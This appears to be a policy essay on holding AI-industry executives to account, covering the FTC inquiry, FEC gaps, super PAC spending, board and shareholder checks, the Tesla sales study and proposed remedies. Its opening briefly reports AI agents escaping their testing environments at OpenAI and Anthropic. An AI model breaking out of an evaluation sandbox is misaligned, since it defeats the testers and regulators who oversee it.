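The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The agency has no specific law on AI safety and is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it had opened the inquiry earlier in the year. The news came out on 30 September, a day after both companies signed the accord in the presence of FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Four days later Trump named Ferguson to the Super Intelligence Force. Stan reports that the force's job includes coordinating the government's dealings with the companies Ferguson was investigating.

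The FTC then demanded documents about the incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The incidents are a sufficient reason for the inquiry. Neither capture nor retaliation explains it well, since the agency is investigating both a company whose president is a major Trump donor and one that Trump has denounced. The inquiry could also make up for the accord's lack of penalties.

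Ferguson's two jobs could still distort the result. As a member of the Force, he needs the companies to meet voluntary deadlines, and he might go easier on them as FTC chair to keep their cooperation. He could also keep the investigation open to pressure them into concessions unrelated to consumer protection, which would be rent extraction without a donation. Conflict-of-interest law does not help, because his conflict is between two public duties. The commission also has no Democratic members left to object.

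If the FTC closed the case without explanation soon after one of the companies made a concession to the White House, that would be one sign of such a bargain. A published settlement with specific duties would suggest ordinary enforcement.

The inquiry may also lead developers and evaluators to conclude that it is safer to publish less, even if the FTC wants METR mainly as a witness. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins themselves, and METR is one of the few independent bodies that can check companies' accounts of their models. The FTC has said that people at other AI companies received similar demands. If some of those companies had reported no incidents, the case for publishing less would be weaker, because staying silent would not have prevented the demands.

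## Who can hold politically active executives to account

The FTC can demand documents about an AI company's products, but it has no power over its leaders' donations or their calls to officials. Other bodies could penalise an AI leader for political conduct, but each oversees only part of it. The Federal Election Commission, which is responsible for election money, could not enforce the law during the 2026 campaign.

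### The Federal Election Commission

Super PACs regularly report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If four of its six members agree, the FEC can investigate a committee, negotiate a fine or sue.

The most detailed complaint about AI money came on 5 May 2026, when the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, accused Leading the Future's two spending arms, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding whom they paid (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The group's article *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 per cent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

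Both companies were formed on the same day in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that they are registered in Delaware and list mail centres as their addresses. By late October the payments had reached $21.3 million and $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

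Federal law requires a committee to report who actually received its money and for what. The super PACs reported that two new companies supplied almost everything, from advertising production to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center thinks the companies passed the work to established firms. Leading the Future has called its tactics legal. The case depends on whether the two companies do real work of their own.

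The watchdog suggests that established firms may want to stay unnamed to avoid publicity about working for the AI industry, or because they fear losing clients, since politicians expect consultants to serve only one party. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", whereas the network had promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". A firm that worked on both would have to explain this to its clients.

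Illegal coordination is harder to catch when consultants' names are missing, because a super PAC and a candidate who share a consultant can pass plans through that person. The AI leaders' own role is still visible because both super PACs report their donors.

The FEC could not act on the complaint because it lost its quorum in April 2025, after President Trump dismissed a Democratic member and two Republicans resigned. It then had two members throughout the midterm campaign. It still published reports and flagged excessive contributions, but it could not open investigations or approve penalties. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties.

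*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Confirming both would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party, so any one of them could block a case. Most of the Delaware payments date from 2026, and the FEC would have until 2031 to seek penalties for those. Under federal law, a complainant can also sue the FEC for failing to act within 120 days, though such cases are slow.

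### Donors behind nonprofits

Even a fully staffed FEC would not learn who funds most 501(c)(4) nonprofits, and since 2020 these groups have not had to give their donors' names to the IRS either. The public knows that Anthropic gave to one such group, Public First Action, because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in contributions from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. That figure is a minimum, because outsiders cannot count gifts to nonprofits that neither side has disclosed.

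The law forbids giving money in someone else's name. On 30 November, CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* (2026) accused a little-known nonprofit of doing this with millions of dollars for a super PAC in Alaska's Senate race. The case has no known link to AI, but an AI leader could use the same arrangement. A super PAC can also legally keep its donors hidden until after a vote by timing its spending. The Campaign Legal Center describes one, also unconnected to AI, that started spending so late that its first list of donors came out after the primaries it was trying to influence.

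### Congress and inspectors general

Congressional committees can obtain much more information than the FEC can, if the majority wants it. They can subpoena documents and testimony from officials and executives, while members of the minority can usually only ask. In February 2025 Democrats on the House Oversight Committee moved to subpoena Musk about DOGE, and Republicans blocked the motion by 20 votes to 19. Warren and her colleagues, who were also in the minority, could only ask how many days Sacks had worked, and the White House did not give a number.

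Minority staff can still produce useful findings from public records. In April 2025 the Democratic staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated that Musk and his companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal investigations and lawsuits. The estimate showed how much he stood to gain from lenient officials, but not whether he had asked for leniency.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so their chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Enforcing one against the administration is difficult, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt, and civil suits can outlast a Congress. Company executives are easier to compel, because a company can't claim executive privilege over its internal emails. Its text messages with officials would also show who contacted whom. The new Senate majority can also refuse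 to confirm nominees with conflicts of interest, though that would not have affected Sacks, whose post needed no confirmation.

Inspectors general are investigators inside federal agencies. They can see almost all of an agency's records and subpoena documents from companies, but they can only report what they find and refer crimes to prosecutors. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

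The Pentagon has an inspector general, who could check whether officials kept Emil Michael away from decisions about xAI while he owned its shares. The White House Office has no inspector general, so none could review Sacks's waivers. If the administration moves testing-centre officials there, as it reportedly plans to, the Commerce Department's inspector general would no longer have authority over them.

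### Boards and shareholders

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, and its shareholders can replace the directors. Many AI leaders hold shares with extra votes, which weakens both powers. Zuckerberg owns about a seventh of Meta but casts about 60 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

Musk's companies have other protections. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Texas as its state of incorporation in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before listing its shares. Since 2025 Texas has let companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent of the shares, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, also a Texas company, set its minimum at the full 3 per cent, which would be a $30 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion.

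Tesla is also the best test of whether a board can restrain a leader's politics. Its investors pleaded with Musk early in 2025 to step back from DOGE, according to Fortune (2025). That September, Tesla told shareholders that the directors who designed his new pay package had received assurances that his political involvement would wind down. Shareholders approved the package, worth up to $1 trillion, in November, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's news list. Musk then gave more to the 2026 midterms than he had in 2024. Dow (2026) argues in *No single person has spent more money to harm EVs* that the money supported opponents of electric cars, Tesla's main product. Dow writes for a trade publication that is critical of Musk, but if the argument is right, Tesla's directors had a business reason to object as well as a political one.

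Investors can learn little from securities filings about a leader's politics. The SEC has no rule requiring companies to disclose political spending, and Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop it from finishing one. Companies also don't have to list a chief executive's personal donations or calls to officials in their filings. They must still warn of serious risks to the business. In April 2025, Tesla said that "changing political sentiment" could reduce demand, without mentioning Musk. Shareholders can propose a vote on political disclosure, but the result is usually advisory, and a founder with most of the votes can defeat the proposal.

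Some AI companies have given part of the power to hold executives to account to people without a financial stake. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit business, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose most of Anthropic's board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its power. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned on 22 November, with a new board.

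The 2023 dispute was about candour rather than donations or lobbying, but a board that could not dismiss its chief executive over candour would probably struggle to dismiss one over a super PAC. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The safety accord of September 2026 contains a similar provision without the force of law. Neither would necessarily cover politics, although a safety committee could reasonably ask whether the chief executive was lobbying against the safety rules the company said it supported.

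### OpenAI's president and his donations

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI tried to separate itself from Brockman's gifts in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It conceded that employees' political activity "can raise questions" about what the company believes.

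OpenAI may be legally barred from giving to super PACs, so the absence of corporate donations is weak evidence that it chose not to give. The company has had Pentagon work since 2025, and federal contractors cannot make such gifts, although a parent company can sometimes give when a subsidiary holds the contract.

Some evidence suggests that Brockman's donations were separate from OpenAI's policy. Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, while OpenAI welcomed the amended version of his RAISE Act. If OpenAI had been directing the network, it would have been paying to oppose Bores over a law it could accept. No public evidence shows that OpenAI reimbursed Brockman, which would be illegal, or asked him to give.

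Other evidence, however, connects Brockman's political giving to OpenAI. The company and Leading the Future both wanted a single national standard in place of state laws. Brockman told staff that his pledge had become a distraction, which implies that it was affecting the company. Officials who get help from a super PAC also know where its donors work, so the gift can win goodwill for OpenAI even if the company had no part in it.

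The same test gives a clearer answer for Anthropic, which can't disown the aims of the network Amodei personally supports because it gave that network corporate money. Andreessen and Horowitz run the firm that bears their names, so separating their politics from the firm's would mean little.

Unless OpenAI makes its claim of separation easier to check, the public has to take it on trust. The company could publish its contacts with officials about bills that Leading the Future was campaigning on, and keep executives who fund political groups out of its meetings with the politicians those groups support.

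### Employees

Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, so they have more influence over their employers than most workers do. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2025, however, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Staff pressure depends on what employees want. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used that pressure to restore their chief executive, and many of them owned equity whose value depended on the company staying intact. Companies can also retaliate, because most American workers have no legal protection for political protest at work. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel.

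Brockman's retreat in September 2026 is the closest thing to a success for internal pressure on political donations. But $25 million had reached the network by then, and because public criticism was also growing, it is uncertain how much staff pressure contributed.

### Customers and the Tesla study

Customers can punish a leader by buying from someone else. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. The campaign's effect is hard to measure because OpenAI took over Anthropic's Pentagon work within weeks, which gave users another reason to leave.

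Car sales provide better data. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025. It compares counties by the Democratic share of the presidential vote and treats October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, as the start of any effect. Tesla's ageing models should put off buyers of both parties, so a decline concentrated in Democratic counties would point to Musk.

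The study first compared how sales changed in more and less Democratic counties. This comparison could show a change of direction but not its size, because Tesla had already been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties before October 2022. The study then used two other methods.

- **Extending the old trend.** Imagine one county with only Democratic voters and another with only Republicans. Before October 2022 the gap between them in monthly Tesla purchases grew by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month. The difference of 0.2 is the estimated Musk effect, and it accumulates. After 30 months, the Democratic county was buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles, relative to the Republican one, than the old trend implied.
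- **Comparing Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars.** This removes anything that changed Democrats' interest in such cars in general. The first method had suggested that nearly every lost Tesla sale went to a rival electric or hybrid car. Each one therefore widens the gap between Tesla and its rivals by two cars, so Gillingham and colleagues halved the result.

The first method gave an estimate of 1.02 million lost Tesla sales between October 2022 and April 2025, equal to 67 per cent of the number actually sold. The second gave 1.26 million, or 83 per cent. Rival electric and hybrid cars sold 17 to 22 per cent more than they otherwise would have.

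*Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (Axios, 2025) reported that industry analysts doubted the size of the effect. The higher estimate implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold nearly 1.1 million cars a year in the United States, but its best year was about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for more than that and cut back when sales stalled.

The second method would also overstate the loss if something other than Musk made Democrats in particular prefer rival brands after 2022. For example, Tesla may have run out of new buyers first in the Democratic areas where it had sold best. The estimates also assume that Musk attracted no additional Republican buyers to Tesla, which several surveys support. The direction of the effect is well established, but its exact size is less certain.

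The study also doesn't show how much Musk's donations alone hurt Tesla, because it measures the combined effect of all his partisan activity, including his changes to Twitter and his work at DOGE.

Later evidence is mixed on whether the damage lasted. Tesla delivered 480,126 cars worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 25 per cent more than a year earlier, and its shares had risen over 40 per cent in twelve months, according to ABC News' *Tesla sales rose last quarter* (2026). But a German study reported in ntv's *Schlechtes Musk-Image lässt Teslas Marktanteil schrumpfen* (2026) attributed Tesla's falling share of a growing market to Musk's image. In December, Woo's *Tesla brand sentiment* (2026) reported a survey in which electric car buyers ranked Tesla last.

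Customers who objected to the public partisanship of Tesla's chief executive cost the company a great deal of money, but he spent more on politics the next year. Customers can't react to a leader who quietly phones the president about a testing rule, because they don't know about the call. Nvidia is even less exposed to customer pressure, because the companies that buy most of its chips have few good alternatives.

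### Remedies and the gaps they would close

The proposals below come from watchdogs, researchers and existing rules in other fields. The last column applies each one to a case from 2024 to 2026.

| Remedy | Gap | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of executives' contacts with officials | Lobbying reports leave out most chief executives' calls | The public would know whether Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg before he shelved the May 2026 order |
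| Stricter recusal and waiver rules | The White House grants waivers to its own staff | Sacks would have needed outside approval to keep his AI investments |
| Pay-to-play limits | Executives can give while their companies seek government business | Brockman's gifts might have put OpenAI's federal contracts at risk |
| Ethics rules for transition teams | Advisers to an incoming mayor need disclose little | Altman would have had to declare OpenAI's interest in tax breaks |
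| Donor disclosure before elections | Nonprofits can hide donors | Voters would know who else funded each AI network |
| Independent funding for technical expertise | Officials depend on developers' accounts of their models | Testers could have checked more models themselves |

A contact log would work best if officials kept it, because they already have calendars and call records. The Federal Communications Commission's rule on private lobbying shows that chief executives can tolerate such a requirement. To be useful, the log would have to cover unplanned conversations. Otherwise it would omit Zuckerberg's talk with Speaker Johnson at a state dinner.

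Presidents would object that advisers speak less frankly when others will read about the conversation, and Congress may lack the constitutional power to make a president log his own calls. Developers also sometimes need to privately warn the government about a dangerous flaw. Publishing the date and topic after a delay would address most of that concern. A log could establish the order of events, but it could not prove influence because it would not reveal what anyone said.

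Stricter waiver rules could give the Office of Government Ethics a veto and set a fixed dollar limit on what an official may keep. The strongest objection is that people with current knowledge of AI would refuse to serve. Letting special government employees defer tax when they sell investments to avoid a conflict, as full officials can, could reduce this problem. Without deferral, a venture capitalist who joins part-time has an extra reason to keep the shares. Stricter rules could also drive people into informal advising, which requires no waiver, as with Sacks's call in May 2026.

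Ethics rules for transition teams are less burdensome but would probably do less good. A city could require co-chairs to declare their employers' business with it and stay out of those subjects. Volunteers who serve for a few weeks might find the forms a nuisance, but the forms would record facts such as OpenAI's request to San Francisco for tax breaks.

### Pay-to-play limits

The SEC's Rule 206(4)-5, which covers firms that manage money for state and city pension funds, is a model for holding politically active executives to account. If certain staff at a firm give more than a set limit to an official who can influence a fund's choice of manager, the firm may not take fees from that fund for two years. The limit is $350 per election for a candidate the donor can vote for and $150 for any other candidate.

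The SEC can enforce its campaign contributions rule without proving that the official did a favour. Perkins Coie's *SEC Enforces Campaign Contributions Rule* lists ten settlements announced together, with penalties from $35,000 to $100,000. One firm paid $35,000 for a $400 gift to the mayor of New York, and another paid $75,000 for $10,000 given to the governor of Wisconsin. The lost fees can be much larger than the penalty. If a fund paid a manager $2 million a year, a $1,000 gift would cost that manager $4 million in fees over two years.

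A rule for AI companies could bar a company from new federal contracts for two years after a senior executive made a large political gift. It would apply equally to Amodei's $1 million and Brockman's $25 million. It could also protect executives from rent extraction, because they could tell a politician's fundraiser who pressed them for money that the law forbade them to give.

Free speech law is a serious obstacle to limiting executives' political gifts. Courts have upheld pay-to-play limits and, in 2015, a ban on federal contractors' gifts to candidates, because giving money to officials who award government business invites corruption. But the courts do not apply that reasoning to super PACs, which received the largest AI gifts. A rule that covered only gifts to candidates would more easily survive a court challenge, but it would leave out nearly all the money. The Campaign Legal Center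 wants the Supreme Court's approach overturned, which would take a new majority on the court or a constitutional amendment.

The penalty is also poorly suited to AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so a $200 million contract is worth about 0.02 per cent of either company. A chip export licence matters far more to Nvidia than a federal contract, and the rule would not cover export licences. The government might also lose a supplier it needs because of one executive's politics.

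### Donor disclosure and free speech

Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* calls on Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before Election Day and to put online advertisements under the same rules as television. Courts are more likely to uphold such rules than a spending limit. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in 2010, in the same decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. But in 2021 it struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, because fear of exposure can stop people from joining causes.

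The fear that disclosure will expose donors to retaliation is reasonable for small donors to unpopular groups, and a high threshold, such as $10,000, would protect them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the fear harder to dismiss for AI companies, since a president who punishes critics could use a donor list to find them. But Anthropic announced its own gift, and Amodei's was in public filings, so the largest donors on both sides already run much of that risk.

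### Paying for independent expertise

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research and advocacy from sources independent of the industry, and giving civil society groups better access to policymakers. These measures are meant to let officials check what a company tells them.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of only $10 million a year. The known political gifts in the Campaign Legal Center's count would fund it for 18 years.

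Industry fees would be easier to get through Congress but would give the companies a say over the centre's budget. Tax funding would avoid that but expose the centre to pressure from politicians. More money would not have kept Collin Burns in his job or made the centre resume publishing its evaluations. To prevent such problems, Congress would have to give the centre a fixed-term director, a legal duty to publish its findings and a multi-year budget. The centre would still employ people who had worked at AI companies, since few others have built the models it evaluates, and it would need the same rules on selling shares as everyone else.
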